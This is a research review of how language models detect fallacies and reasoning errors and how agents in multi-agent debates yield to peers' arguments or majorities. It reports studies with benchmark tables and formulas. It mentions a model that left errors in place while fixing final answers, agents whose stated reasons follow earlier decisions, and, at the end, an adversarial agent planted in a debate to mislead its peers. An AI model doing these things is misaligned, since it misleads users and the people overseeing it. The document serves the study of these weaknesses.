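Blodgett and colleagues tried to make the task more precise by writing tests for 25 fallacies. One of their examples of a slippery slope is that if we allow pet cats, someone will eventually have a pet alligator. An argument counts as a slippery slope only if the later event is a more extreme version of the first, the argument presents the first as an indirect cause of the later one, and both events are intentional or appear so. Human annotators using such tests agreed fairly well, with F1 scores of 0.59 to 0.73 against the final labels. The best language model, OpenAI's o1 from 2024, scored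 0.08, though working through the tests improved the models' performance.

Even these tests required some factual knowledge. Blodgett and colleagues dropped the ordinary straw man from their list because an annotator cannot recognise a distorted position without knowing the original. They kept only a narrower version that requires little outside knowledge. Similarly, nobody can see the jump from cells to patients in the hydroxychloroquine claim without knowing that the study used cells.

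Their experiment measured how well models label fallacies, not whether the labels help to identify misinformation. In *LogicJitter*, Herranz-Celotti and Viviani (2026) came closer to testing the second question. They trained language models on automatically generated logic games, some with valid reasoning and some with fallacies, and then used the models to detect misinformation. They report that the training improved detection without any additional labelled examples of misinformation, and that it was highly effective in smaller models.

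This gives some support to the view that reasoning matters, but it doesn't make a fallacy a reliable sign of falsehood. Training on logic games might help a model compare a claim with its stored knowledge, or follow the task more carefully. To measure what fallacy detection adds, researchers could give the same fact-checker the same claims and evidence, with and without correct fallacy labels, and count the false claims it catches and the true claims it wrongly rejects.

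The case for fallacy detection is stronger when a claim cites a particular study, because the checker can then ask whether that study supports it. Fallacy detection can also help explain a verdict that rests on other evidence. *Detecting Fallacies in Climate Misinformation* (2024) argues that an effective correction must explain both the facts and the fallacy. In the hydroxychloroquine case, a reader who learns only that the claim is unsupported may wonder why a real study seemed to support it. Glockner and colleagues designed Missci for this kind of explanation. They asked models only to explain how a claim departed from the study it cited, and left the reader to judge whether the claim was true.

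## Whether recognising an error protects a model from it

A model may accept a bad argument even when it recognises the error. In one LoFa conversation, Llama correctly described the trick in an argument about the World Cup and then chose the wrong answer. Training models to detect reasoning errors should make them more resistant if they accept bad arguments because they fail to recognise them, but that may not be the main reason.

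### Fallacies in conversation

*Beyond Detection* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares how well five models detect fallacies when asked to and how often they point them out unprompted. Its benchmark, ISFallacy, has 1,260 short scenes in Chinese, 210 for each of six fallacies. GPT-4-Turbo drafted the scenes, and three master's students corrected them, removing clues such as a remark that a discussion had turned into a quarrel. The researchers expanded the set to 50,400 scenes by varying the characters' relationships and personalities.

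In one scene, a father wants to limit his son's time online because too much of it harms his studies and health. The son replies that his father makes it sound as if he does nothing online but play games and watch videos. This is a straw man because the father never said that.

The test has two stages. In the first, the model plays the character who hears the fallacy, and it can reply freely. In the second, a character introduced as a close friend asks whether the model would do what the fallacy encourages, such as reconsider the limit, and then asks why. Niu and colleagues added the friend because a model might recognise a fallacy but not point it out, out of politeness.

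GPT-4-Turbo judged the replies and was given an explanation of the fallacy. A reply showed awareness if it said there was a fallacy, named the type, or explained what was wrong with the reasoning. For example, a buyer shows awareness by objecting that ten customers cannot represent a whole market, but not by ordering apples in bulk because the seller's customers liked them. The awareness rate is the share of scenes with an aware reply, excluding those where the judge could not tell.

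The table gives percentages. The two detection columns come from a separate task in which the researchers asked the models directly whether a text contained a fallacy.

| Model | Detection score (F1) | Fallacies detected | Aware in free reply | Aware after both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 82.08 | 69.60 | 11.59 | 21.35 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 97.06 | 94.29 | 18.73 | 27.06 |
| GLM-4 | 74.60 | 59.49 | 13.97 | 31.83 |
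| Llama 3 70B | 92.63 | 86.27 | 29.44 | 38.17 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 96.34 | 92.94 | 36.03 | 52.69 |

GPT-4-Turbo scored 97 on detection but showed awareness in only 27% of scenes. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model (one trained to write out a long chain of steps before answering), did better, but its awareness rate was still far below its detection score.

### What the two scores measure

The detection scores have a flaw. F1 combines recall, the share of fallacies that a model finds, with precision, the share of flagged texts that really contain one:

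**F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)**

When precision and recall are equal, F1 must have the same value. The paper lists 94.29% for both GPT-4-Turbo's precision and its recall, but 97.06% for its F1. The F1 scores of all five models would be correct if their precision were 100%.

All 1,260 scenes contain a fallacy, so no flag can be wrong and precision is automatically 100%. The paper describes no scenes without fallacies for comparison, so the detection scores do not measure false alarms, which were common when Glockner and colleagues tested models on true claims.

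The awareness rate, by contrast, can undercount success. Niu and colleagues describe a debate about teaching philosophy in schools, in which one speaker says that people without a philosophical education can hardly judge the matter. The model, playing the other speaker, kept its proposal and repeated its reasons. It had resisted the fallacy, but was counted as unaware because it did not object to the personal attack.

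In the grading instructions for *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark for reasoning models, a "silent correction" is when a model drops an earlier error without acknowledging it. An agent that does this still passes on the right answer, but it doesn't warn the next agent about the bad argument.

Niu and colleagues acknowledge that a model can refuse bad advice because it disputes the facts it is given, without noticing the fallacy. But their tables do not show how often the models refused, so readers cannot calculate a resistance rate from them. It is also unclear what would count as a mistake in some scenes. In one, a wife tells her husband that they can either clean the house together this weekend or go to the cinema. The benchmark labels this a false dilemma, but a husband who agrees to clean has done nothing wrong, and few people would reply by listing the other options.

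Awareness also depended heavily on the character the model played. On a sample of 540 scenes, GPT-4-Turbo's awareness rate was about 26% with no assigned personality, 60% when the character was "critical", and 5% when it was "insecure". One word in a role description is unlikely to teach a model anything new about fallacies. It may make the model examine the argument more closely or speak up more readily. Because there were no fallacy-free scenes, the results cannot rule out that the critical character objected whether or not an argument was fallacious.

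The score also depends on how much explanation a reply must include. When Niu and colleagues required replies to identify the fallacy, name its type, explain it and state when it arises, DeepSeek-R1's rate fell from 52.69% to 36.9%. In the free replies alone, the rate fell from 36.03% to 2.1%.

GPT-4-Turbo found 94% of the fallacies when asked directly, but it did not mention the fallacy in nearly three-quarters of the scenes, even when the friend asked for its reasons. This gap is good evidence that models often do not mention fallacies they can detect unless asked about them, but weaker evidence that the fallacies persuaded them.

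### Finding the first wrong step

Chains of reasoning allow a more exact test than conversations because they often have a single step where the reasoning first goes wrong. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a dataset of flawed reasoning written by language models. The models of the time struggled to find the mistakes, even in clear-cut cases. But when the researchers told them where a mistake was, the models could often correct it, and their accuracy rose on all five tasks. This suggests that detection was the weak point and that better detection should have led to better answers.

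Reasoning models have since improved on this test. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) compared GPT-4 with OpenAI's reasoning model o3 and several other models. The table gives the percentage of cases in which each model located the first wrong step. The last two columns show two versions of one Qwen model, only one of which reasons at length before answering.

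| Task | GPT-4 | o3 | Qwen3-30B Instruct | Qwen3-30B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing brackets in the right order | 17.1 | 88.7 | 15.2 | 38.1 |
| Logical deduction | 40.7 | 82.7 | 57.2 | 76.8 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 44.0 | 91.0 | 76.0 | 76.4 |
| Tracking objects as people swap them | 62.3 | 92.0 | 82.9 | 83.8 |
| Sorting words | 35.0 | 64.3 | 2.8 | 50.8 |

Reasoning training often helps a model find errors, but not always. GPT-4 and o3 differ in much more than reasoning, so the two Qwen models offer a fairer comparison. The reasoning version scored far higher on three tasks but less than one point higher on the other two. Another reasoning model, a 70-billion-parameter Llama trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, located only 25% of the errors in logical deduction, fewer than GPT-4.

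GPT-4o often fails to locate the first error in a wrong maths solution, even when it has the correct solution to compare against. Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar (2025), in *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, tested it on 1,002 wrong answers to school maths problems and 2,077 wrong solutions to harder ones. It located the first error in 54% of the easier set and 39% of the harder one. With the correct solution in its prompt, these figures rose to 64% and 44%.

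The reference solution helped so little partly because students often solve a problem differently. In one example, the student used six steps and an unknown *x*, while the reference solution used three steps and no unknown, so few of their lines could be compared. Srivatsa and colleagues therefore had each model first write a corrected version of the student's work that kept the student's method. This raised GPT-4o's score on the harder problems to 49%, and the largest Llama 3.1's from 40% to 48%.

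One model trained specially to solve maths problems became less accurate when given help. On the easier set, its accuracy fell from 45% to 30% with the reference solution and to 19% with its own rewrite of the student's work. In these rewrites, it often left the first mistake in place and added new errors later so that the final answer came out right.

A model's ability to solve a problem was a poor predictor of whether it could find the error in someone else's attempt. *An Enigma of Artificial Reason* (2026) describes a similar gap in reasoning models between producing arguments and evaluating them, and links it to weak vigilance against flawed reasoning. People show the reverse pattern, according to research Pecher cites. However, Srivatsa and colleagues tested models older than the best reasoning models, and every solution in their test contained an error, so again false alarms were not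 measured.

A correct final answer helps even less when the flawed solution also reaches it. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 such cases. In eight, the model abandoned the line of thought containing the error or corrected the error before concluding. Seven errors concerned side claims, and seven were calculation slips that did not change the answer. In only two did the argument for the answer fail. A detection score that counts all 24 errors equally may therefore be a poor guide to how much harm a model would let through.

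### Recovering from an inserted mistake

In their main experiment, von Recum and colleagues came closer to testing resistance. They took a model's own correct reasoning, cut it off at one of five points, inserted a disruption there and let the model continue. The disruptions included a wrong step, an invented mathematical fact and a paragraph from Wikipedia. They did not tell the model to look for errors. They repeated each test eight times and counted the model as robust if it reached the right answer at least five times.

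The reasoning models recovered from the inserted errors almost every time in most conditions. In one problem, putting a 5 in front of a two-digit number gives a number 12 less than nine times the original. The researchers inserted the false statement that multiplying any two-digit number by 9 gives 10 less than the number with a 5 in front. The model wrote "Wait, no, that's not quite right" and went back to the wording of the problem. Two of the strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even when the researchers inserted five wrong steps, with some of the model's own reasoning between each step and the next.

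Such expressions of doubt seem to help models recover. They became more frequent just after a disruption and returned to normal within about five sentences. When the researchers had another model paraphrase the earlier reasoning, which removed most of the doubt but kept the content, accuracy fell more consistently than after any other change. However, paraphrasing also changes other features of the style. Adding the word "Wait" after an inserted wrong step improved recovery by less than one percentage point on average, perhaps because recovery was already so high.

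These results are much better than those in LoFa, but the test was also easier. Von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had already solved, and the model could always check an inserted step against the problem. No one defended the mistake when the model rejected it. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) instead inserted an unhelpful thought before the model had done any work of its own. Von Recum and colleagues report that reasoning models struggle to recover from a misleading start.

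A model can also recover without detecting the error, by ignoring the inserted step and working the problem again. This takes extra computation, and an inserted wrong step lengthened the remaining reasoning by about 9% to 32% in eight of the nine models listed and by 390% in the ninth.

### Where an error shows and where it began

Even a checker that notices something wrong may blame the wrong step. Suppose Ana is twice as old as Ben, and in five years their ages will add up to 40. A model reasons as follows:

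1. Ben is *b* years old now, and Ana is 2*b*.
2. In five years their ages will add up to 3*b* + 5.
3. So 3*b* + 5 = 40.
4. So *b* = 35/3, and Ben is about 11.7 years old.

The mistake is in line 2, which adds five years for only one of the two people. The sum should be 3*b* + 10, which makes Ben 10. Lines 3 and 4 are propagated errors. The last line is the first that looks odd, because puzzles of this kind usually have whole-number answers, but its arithmetic is correct. In tests by Srivatsa and colleagues, models similarly located errors caused by misreading the question much later than they occurred.

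*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents PRO, a method for tracing an error back to its origin. A language model checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it properly supports what comes next. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, the model divides that part of the reasoning into smaller pieces and checks again. It then lists up to five possible origins, rewrites each one to see whether the inconsistency disappears, and chooses the most likely one.

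Rewriting is an imperfect test because the right repair could look wrong. In the age problem, correcting line 2 to 3*b* + 10 would make it conflict with line 3, which still contains 3*b* + 5. PRO's choice also depends on other evidence, which may reduce this problem.

Wang and colleagues compared PRO with GoV, a method that checks only forwards. On 400 school maths solutions, the two performed similarly with three of the four models. On 450 medical solutions, PRO found the first error more often but also flagged more correct solutions as wrong. The table gives the percentages.

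| Model running the check | First error located, GoV | First error located, PRO | Correct solutions passed, GoV | Correct solutions passed, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 27.6 | 40.0 | 81.8 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 28.9 | 38.2 | 80.4 | 72.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 33.8 | 42.2 | 59.1 | 48.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 12.4 | 27.1 | 88.4 | 86.7 |

With DeepSeek-V3.2, PRO flagged about half of the correct solutions. A medical assistant that raised so many false alarms would be hard to use, even if it traced real errors well.

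You and colleagues deal with propagated errors in another way. Their method, ARES, judges each step only by the earlier steps that have themselves passed, so a bad line cannot lend support to later ones. Because a checker is often unsure, ARES keeps each step as a premise with a probability equal to its support. A step's score is its average support over the possible sets of premises:

**score = sum over all premise sets of (probability of the set × support that the set gives the step)**

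Suppose the checker assigns a 20% probability that line 2 of the age problem follows. Line 3 follows completely if line 2 is among its premises and not at all otherwise, so its score is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0, or 0.2. Line 4 inherits this score.

The number of premise sets doubles with every step, so ARES estimates the average from random samples. For a chain of *m* steps, the number of samples *N* that keeps every estimate within *ε* of the exact score, with probability at least 1 − *δ*, is:

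**N = ln(2m/δ) ÷ (2ε²)**

Scoring ten steps to within 0.1 with 90% probability requires 265 samples. In practice, 17 samples gave similar results on most of the datasets.

ARES did best on artificial proofs that You and colleagues built to contain propagated errors. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, its average F1 was 90%, compared with 63% when the same model judged the whole chain at once. On PRMBench, a set of mathematical solutions, both methods scored about 64%. You and colleagues explain that errors propagate less in naturally occurring reasoning, and that the datasets do not always label propagated errors. ARES also cannot make up for a checker that misjudges individual steps. With a small Qwen model as the checker, simpler methods did better on both datasets of naturally occurring reasoning.

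### Signs of an error inside the model

A model's internal calculations may contain signs of an error that its text does not mention. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026) looked for these signs with a probe, a simple classifier applied to the numbers a model computes as it processes text. They trained it on 100 maths problems to predict whether a solution would end in a wrong answer.

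For one small Qwen model, the probe gave a wrong solution a higher error score than a correct one about 95% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Yet the model rated its confidence at 4.55 out of 5 for wrong solutions, almost as high as the 4.87 for correct ones. The probe was less accurate, at 72% to 85%, on the other four models with results on new problems.

Yuan and colleagues then tried to use the signal to improve the answers of two Qwen models, in four ways:

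- They shifted the internal numbers away from the pattern that the probe associated with errors. Accuracy changed by between −6 and +4 percentage points.
- They generated 12 solutions per problem and chose the one with the lowest error score. The smaller model was then right 62% of the time, compared with 75% for a majority vote.
- They asked the models to revise their solutions. Accuracy fell by 3 points, and rose by only 1 when they asked for revisions only of solutions known to be wrong.
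- They copied internal numbers from a correct solution into a new attempt. This never raised accuracy, and one version reduced the smaller model's to zero.

They conclude that the signal can diagnose errors but not fix them. In a further test, however, subtracting the error pattern raised the larger model's accuracy from 33% to 47%, though on a small set of problems. The failed revisions do not necessarily contradict the 2023 finding that models can correct mistakes, because those models were given the location of the mistake, whereas this probe learned only to predict a wrong final answer and could not identify the faulty step.

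It is also uncertain whether the probe detects errors or merely hard problems. Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem. Wrong solutions usually had higher error scores, but only 13 to 24 problems per model had both right and wrong solutions, and the difference was very small for one model. They found no reliable difference for the reasoning model. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) controls for difficulty better by giving a model the same problem with and without an inserted error.

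### How far a detection score predicts resistance

The most direct comparison is *CausalT5k* (2026), which tests models on flawed claims about cause and effect. For example, a claim might overlook a confounder, a third factor that influences both the supposed cause and the supposed effect. Five models identified 77% to 91% of the flaws, but in roughly half of all cases they named the flaw and then gave an answer that ignored it.

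Llama 3.3 70B identified the flaw in 91.2% of cases. In 49.5% of all cases it identified the flaw but failed to act on it, so its answer took the flaw into account in only 41.7%. If it had identified every flaw but acted on the same proportion of them, that figure would have risen only to about 46%. Acting on 80% of the flaws it already identified would have raised it to 73%.

Models can also fail to act on good evidence against a conclusion. *DERELAB* (2026) tests conclusions that are reasonable until new information weakens them, just as "it is a bird, so it can fly" fails once the bird turns out to be a penguin. GPT-5-mini correctly labelled the new information as weakening 95% of the time, but judged the conclusion correctly in only 20% of the same cases. The gap was much smaller for Gemma-4-31B, which scored 97% and 91%.

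*Large Language Models Have Unreliable Understanding of Software Engineering Terminology* (2026) suggests one way a model can notice a possible error and still accept it. Some reasoning models noticed a possible problem with a falsified definition, then explained it away and accepted the definition. In other cases they filled in the missing part themselves, while models that did not reason at length took the definitions literally and rejected them. Reading charitably is useful when a colleague has written carelessly, but it also lets real errors through.

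Detection scores therefore predict resistance poorly when the models being compared already detect most errors. In ISFallacy, GPT-4-Turbo had the highest detection score but the second-lowest awareness rate, and GLM-4 had a higher awareness rate despite having the lowest detection score. Five models are too few to establish a pattern, and awareness is only a rough proxy for resistance. Detection is still worth improving in a verifier, whose only task is to report errors, provided that someone also measures its false alarms. For an agent with any other task, a high detection score is weak evidence of resistance, and designers would need to test whether its answers stay correct when the bad argument arrives as an ordinary message.

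## Whether agents yield to the argument or to their peers

An agent that gives up a correct answer after reading its peers may have found their reasons convincing, or it may have followed them only because they disagreed with it. Better logic would help in the first case but do little in the second. The agent might also have changed its answer anyway when asked again. MINT's adoption rates cannot separate these causes, because its agents read their peers' answers and reasons together.

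### Reconsidering with and without peers

*Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment to test whether agents yield to the argument or to their peers. Five agents, all copies of GPT-4o, answered 4,900 hard multiple-choice exam questions. The researchers kept 1,040 questions on which the agents disagreed, for a total of 5,200 first answers. Each agent then answered again under three conditions, separately and from the same first answer each time. In the first, it saw only its own previous answer and an instruction to reconsider. In the second, it also saw its four peers' answers, and in the third, it saw both their answers and their reasoning.

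The agents changed 37% of their answers when they reconsidered alone, 47% after seeing only their peers' answers, and 51% after reading their peers' reasoning. More than half of the changes made after seeing only answers came from agents that also changed when they reconsidered alone. Counting every change as peer influence would therefore greatly overstate it.

The 37% is high partly because GPT-4o's answers are least stable on questions on which copies of it disagree. The wording of the prompt also matters. On a set of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o changed 9% of its answers when told to answer again and 17% when told to reconsider.

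To isolate the effect of peers, Hao and colleagues looked at the 3,277 cases in which the agent kept its answer when it reconsidered alone. In 29% of them, it adopted a peer's answer after seeing the peers' answers without their reasoning. In 2,183 cases, the agent kept its answer under both conditions, and in 22% of these it adopted a peer's answer when it could also read the reasoning. Agents therefore sometimes yielded to disagreement alone and sometimes only after reading the reasoning.

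### Helpful and harmful switches

| When the agent switched | Switches | Right to wrong | Wrong to right | Wrong to another wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsidering alone | 1,923 | 452 | 727 | 744 |
| Seeing bare answers, but not alone | 960 | 295 | 349 | 316 |
| Only when it could read the reasoning | 487 | 166 | 146 | 175 |

Harmful switches outnumber helpful ones only in the last row, and that difference is small enough to be due to chance. The raw counts also don't show how often a correction was possible. In 49% of the cases where an agent was wrong and kept its answer alone, none of its peers had the right answer.

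Hao and colleagues therefore compared agents that were right with agents that were wrong but had at least one correct peer, and adjusted for how many peers shared each agent's answer. After seeing only their peers' answers, agents gave up 24% of right answers and corrected 33% of wrong ones. After reading their peers' reasoning, they gave up 32% and corrected 40%.

Agents thus moved towards right answers more readily than away from them, but their peers' reasoning did not increase this preference. Both rates rose by seven or eight percentage points, whereas the gap between them should have widened if the reasoning had helped agents tell right from wrong. The reasoning seems only to have made the peers more persuasive.

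Reading each other's reasoning didn't make the group more accurate either. Across all 4,900 questions, a majority vote was right 77.35% of the time whether the agents had reconsidered alone or read each other's reasoning. Compared with reconsidering alone, reading the reasoning corrected the group's answer on 107 questions, made it wrong on another 107, and used 57% more tokens.

### The number of peers

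The number of peers who agreed with an agent made a much larger difference. When agents saw only their peers' answers, an agent with the right answer gave it up 6% of the time if three of its four peers shared it, and 68% of the time if none did. When agents could also read their peers' reasoning, the 68% rose to 96%, while the 6% hardly changed.

Questions that only one agent answers correctly are probably harder, which could explain part of this pattern. A second experiment removed that difference in difficulty by using the same 250 questions throughout, all of which GPT-4o had answered incorrectly. The researchers made up the peers' answers and included no reasons for them.

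| Peers with the right answer | GPT-4o's accuracy after seeing the answers |
|---|---|
| 0 of 4 | 5.6% |
| 1 of 4 | 14.0% |
| 2 of 4 | 61.2% |
| 3 of 4 | 89.2% |

The rise from 14% to 61% cannot come from better arguments, because no agent offered any. The second correct peer added support for the right answer and also ended the majority for a wrong one.

An agent can reasonably follow a majority, but it gives the majority too much weight if it counts copies of one model as independent sources of evidence.

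### What a bad argument adds to a bare answer

Hao and colleagues also tested bad reasoning directly. They showed GPT-4o a question, the correct option presented as its own previous answer, and a response from a single peer that supported a fixed wrong option in one of four ways. They then gave two other models the same material. The table shows the percentage of cases where each model adopted the wrong answer.

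| What the peer provided | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4 | 20.0 | 23.4 |
| The answer and an assertion that it is correct | 64.8 | 23.8 | 37.8 |
| The answer and generic text that could fit any question | 78.2 | 11.8 | 36.4 |
| The answer and plausible wrong reasoning about the question | 87.0 | 37.2 | 54.4 |

These rates don't represent ordinary debates, because the researchers deliberately chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed susceptible, from questions where reading its peers' reasoning appeared to have turned a right answer into a wrong one. In a separate test, they used 14,055 cases that GPT-4o and Qwen3-Plus had both first answered correctly. Three peers then supported a wrong answer and one supported the right answer, all without giving reasons. GPT-4o gave up its right answer in only 5% of these cases. Choosing cases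 that both models first got right favoured easier questions, so the usual rate probably lies between 5% and the rates for the 500 susceptible cases.

The first step of the ladder shows that one peer's bare answer could be enough to make GPT-4o choose a wrong answer. In a similar run with no peer, GPT-4o chose the same wrong answer only 8% of the time. Not all of the 64.4% is conformity, however, because the peer sometimes led GPT-4o back to its own first choice. In 193 of the 500 cases, the wrong answer was the one GPT-4o had originally given, before the researchers told it that its previous answer was the correct option.

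Adding an assertion that the answer was correct did not measurably change how often GPT-4o adopted it, but Qwen3-Plus adopted it 14 percentage points more often.

Hao and colleagues call the third kind of message "invalid" reasoning, but it contains hardly any reasoning. In one example, the peer wrote that its choice "fits the overall context of the question" and that there was no clear reason to exclude it. GPT-4o's adoption rate rose by 13 points, perhaps because the text looked like an argument, though it was also about 130 tokens longer than the bare assertion. In two other versions of the experiment, the rise was only about two points. DeepSeek-V4-Flash became less likely to adopt the answer, similar to how weak appeals to popularity made models less likely to accept claims in the *Lancet Digital Health* study.

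Wrong reasoning about the actual question had the most consistent effect, persuading all three models more often than the generic text did, by 9 to 25 points. For example, one peer argued that a standard model of financial volatility can reflect the tendency of falling prices to cause more volatility than rising ones, which the basic version of that model cannot do. The peer's error is mainly a false premise, and the experiment, like LoFa, did not separate bad logic from false facts.

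The ladder gives a rough idea of how much agents could benefit from better reasoning. If they learned to ignore every bad argument but still responded to the bare answer, adoption rates in these selected cases would fall from 87% to about 64% for GPT-4o, from 37% to 20% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and from 54% to 23% for Qwen3-Plus. That would eliminate more than half of Qwen3-Plus's adoptions but leave most of GPT-4o's. An agent that treated a bad argument as a reason to doubt the answer could lower its rate further.

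### Deciding before writing

An agent that changes its answer usually explains why, but it may have decided before it wrote the explanation. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Who Convinced Whom?* with three small open-weight models on questions about knowledge, moral judgement and safety. Three copies of a model debated each question. In a control condition, each copy reconsidered its answer alone for the same number of rounds.

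The researchers then returned to the cases where an agent had changed its answer. They forced the agent to answer right after reading its prompt, before it wrote any reasoning. The table shows how often this forced answer matched the new answer the agent had given after reasoning.

| Model | After reading peers | Reconsidering alone |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.4% | 22.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 52.4% | 35.4% |
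| Gemma-4-E4B | 48.5% | 12.6% |

In roughly half to two-thirds of the cases where a model switched answers during debate, it already favoured the new answer when it finished reading. The reasoning it wrote afterwards could have overturned that preference but did not produce it. An agent's account of why it changed its mind is therefore weak evidence of what persuaded it.

This does not mean that the agents ignored their peers' arguments, since they had read them by then. To measure what the arguments contributed, Batra and colleagues removed parts of the peers' messages and calculated an adoption margin:

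**adoption margin = log p(peer's answer) − log p(agent's previous answer)**

Here *p* is the probability that the model assigns to an answer. For Qwen3.5-9B, the peers' answers alone raised the margin by 0.59, their reasoning without the final answer line raised it by 1.31, and their complete messages raised it by 1.95. These increases multiply the odds of the peer's answer by about 1.8, 3.7 and 7. If the model had assigned its own answer ten times the probability of the peer's, the complete messages would reduce that to about 1.4 times.

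Reasoning thus had about twice the effect of a bare answer, which seems to conflict with Hao and colleagues' results for GPT-4o. One reason may be that an argument usually reveals which answer it supports, even without its last line, so the effect of the reasoning includes some of the effect of the answer. The studies also used different models and questions, and one measured shifts in probability while the other counted switched answers. This test did not compare sound and unsound reasoning, so it doesn't show whether sound reasoning has more effect.

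The supposed author mattered as well. When Batra and colleagues relabelled a peer's response as the agent's own earlier one, without changing a word, the margin moved towards that response by 0.75 to 1.30. In another test, describing the peer as having a strong rather than a poor track record changed the margin by 0.56 to 1.91. Describing the peer as a professor rather than a member of the public had less effect, from 0.01 to 0.79. Relying on a good track record is reasonable if the description is true, but the agents had no way to check it.

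### What agreement is worth after a debate

When agents follow one another, their agreement becomes weaker evidence. Batra and colleagues measured this with ρ, the correlation between the agents' correctness, which is 0 if their errors are independent and 1 if they are always right or wrong together. For three agents:

**effective number of independent voters = 3 ÷ (1 + 2ρ)**

On questions where they initially disagreed, three agents that debated for twelve rounds were equivalent to only 1.02 to 1.07 independent voters, depending on the model, compared with 1.70 to 2.10 for agents that reconsidered alone.

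Of the groups that began with a two-to-one split and became unanimous within three rounds, 73% to 83% settled on the majority's original answer. Debate was about as accurate as a vote on the first answers, or roughly one percentage point better. But all three agents agreed on a wrong answer 3 to 7 percentage points more often after debating than after reconsidering alone, so a person who took a unanimous answer as confirmation would be misled more often.

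### Why studies of debate reach different results

In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found that agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right, though they show this in charts without giving the rates. Their teams of three used different mixes of GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On common-sense questions, all ten teams scored 0.8 to 8 points lower after two rounds of debate than in a vote on their first answers. On general exam questions and school maths, the change ranged from a 12-point loss to a 5.6-point gain. As in Hao and colleagues' experiment, agents were most likely to give up a right answer when no peer shared it.

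Wu, Li and Li (2025), in *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?*, found large gains on logic puzzles in which knights always tell the truth, knaves always lie and spies may do either. The agents must work out each character's role from what the characters say. The standard team consisted of GPT-5-nano, Qwen-turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, which differ in strength. The agents discussed one character at a time, and each could revise its answer after each discussion.

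On puzzles with four characters, the group's answer was completely right 17% of the time before the debate and 69% afterwards. With eight characters, the figure rose from 3% to 36%. Before the debate, the average agent solved 35% of the four-character puzzles, about twice the group's rate. The vote therefore often overruled an agent that had the solution, and debate apparently let that solution spread.

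Agents that started in a wrong majority usually ended up wrong. Gemini 2.5 Flash agents reached the right answer 34% of the time and GPT-5-mini agents 30%, but Flash-Lite agents in one team did so only 3.6% of the time. When the majority was right, every model stayed right more than 97% of the time.

Wu and colleagues also had DeepSeek-R1 rate the arguments. Agents reached the right answer more than 90% of the time when they followed the sound arguments, but most models reached it less than 55% of the time when they didn't. However, sound arguments in a logic puzzle nearly always lead to the right answer, so an agent that followed them would score well whatever its reason for doing so.

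In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) give the most detailed rates, all as percentages. They ran ten copies of one small model for three rounds on school maths problems with unusually large numbers and on exam questions in subjects such as physics and formal logic. They compared copies that debated with copies that reconsidered alone.

| Model | Questions | Right answers given up in debate | Wrong answers corrected in debate | Group accuracy, debate | Group accuracy, alone |
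|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | Maths | 6.9 | 18.8 | 58.8 | 61.0 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Exam | 12.9 | 18.9 | 60.7 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Maths | 10.9 | 8.0 | 39.3 | 41.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Exam | 21.4 | 15.8 | 45.0 | 47.7 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Maths | 70.0 | 10.7 | 20.7 | 48.3 |
| Ministral 3 8B | Exam | 14.8 | 17.7 | 62.0 | 65.3 |

Debate was less accurate in every row of the table, although the differences for Llama could be due to chance. Some of Hao and colleagues' GPT-4o agents kept their answers when working alone. After reading their peers' reasoning, these agents gave up 26% of their right answers and corrected 25% of their wrong ones. These rates exclude changes that the agents would have made alone, whereas the rates in the table include them.

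Ministral's 70% on maths probably doesn't reflect extreme conformity, because its agents adopted the most common peer answer only 27% of the time and agreed with each other less after debate than after reconsidering alone. Group accuracy also fell, from 48% to 31%, when Bertalanič and Fortuna instead showed them reasoning about unrelated problems. A long and distracting prompt seems to have caused much of the damage, regardless of what the peers argued.

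When Qwen2.5's agents debated the exam questions, they corrected 18.9% of their wrong answers and gave up 12.9% of their right ones, yet debate did worse than reconsidering alone. Bertalanič and Fortuna blame the final vote, but a higher correction rate doesn't guarantee a net gain. If 60 of 100 answers are right at first, the agents would lose about eight right answers and correct about eight of the 40 wrong ones. Debate would then leave accuracy about the same, while reconsidering alone could still improve it.

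The type of question probably explains much of the disagreement between the studies. Logic puzzles such as the Wason selection task have solutions that are easy to check. By contrast, one of Wynn and colleagues' common-sense questions asks what a product that doesn't last has a reputation for doing. The options include "wearing out", "falling apart" and "disintegrating", and a peer's argument for one of these is little more than another opinion.

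The measured benefit of debate also depends on the baseline. Wu and colleagues measured improvement from the agents' first answers, so some of the gain may come from working through the puzzle again, one character at a time. Bertalanič and Fortuna's debates also beat a single first answer in most cases, and raised Qwen2.5's accuracy on maths from 26% to 59%. Debate compared poorly only with agents that had the same chance to revise without peers.

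### Dissenters and instructions to resist

A single agent can also harm a group's performance on purpose. An early study, *MultiAgent Collaboration Attack* (Amayuelas et al., 2024), placed an adversary in a debate to do this, and later researchers cite it as evidence that one persuasive dissenter can succeed. This is consistent with the strong effect of majorities, because an attacker can prepare a plausible argument about the exact question, which a peer that is honestly mistaken may not have. This kind of argument persuaded each of Hao and colleagues' three models most often.

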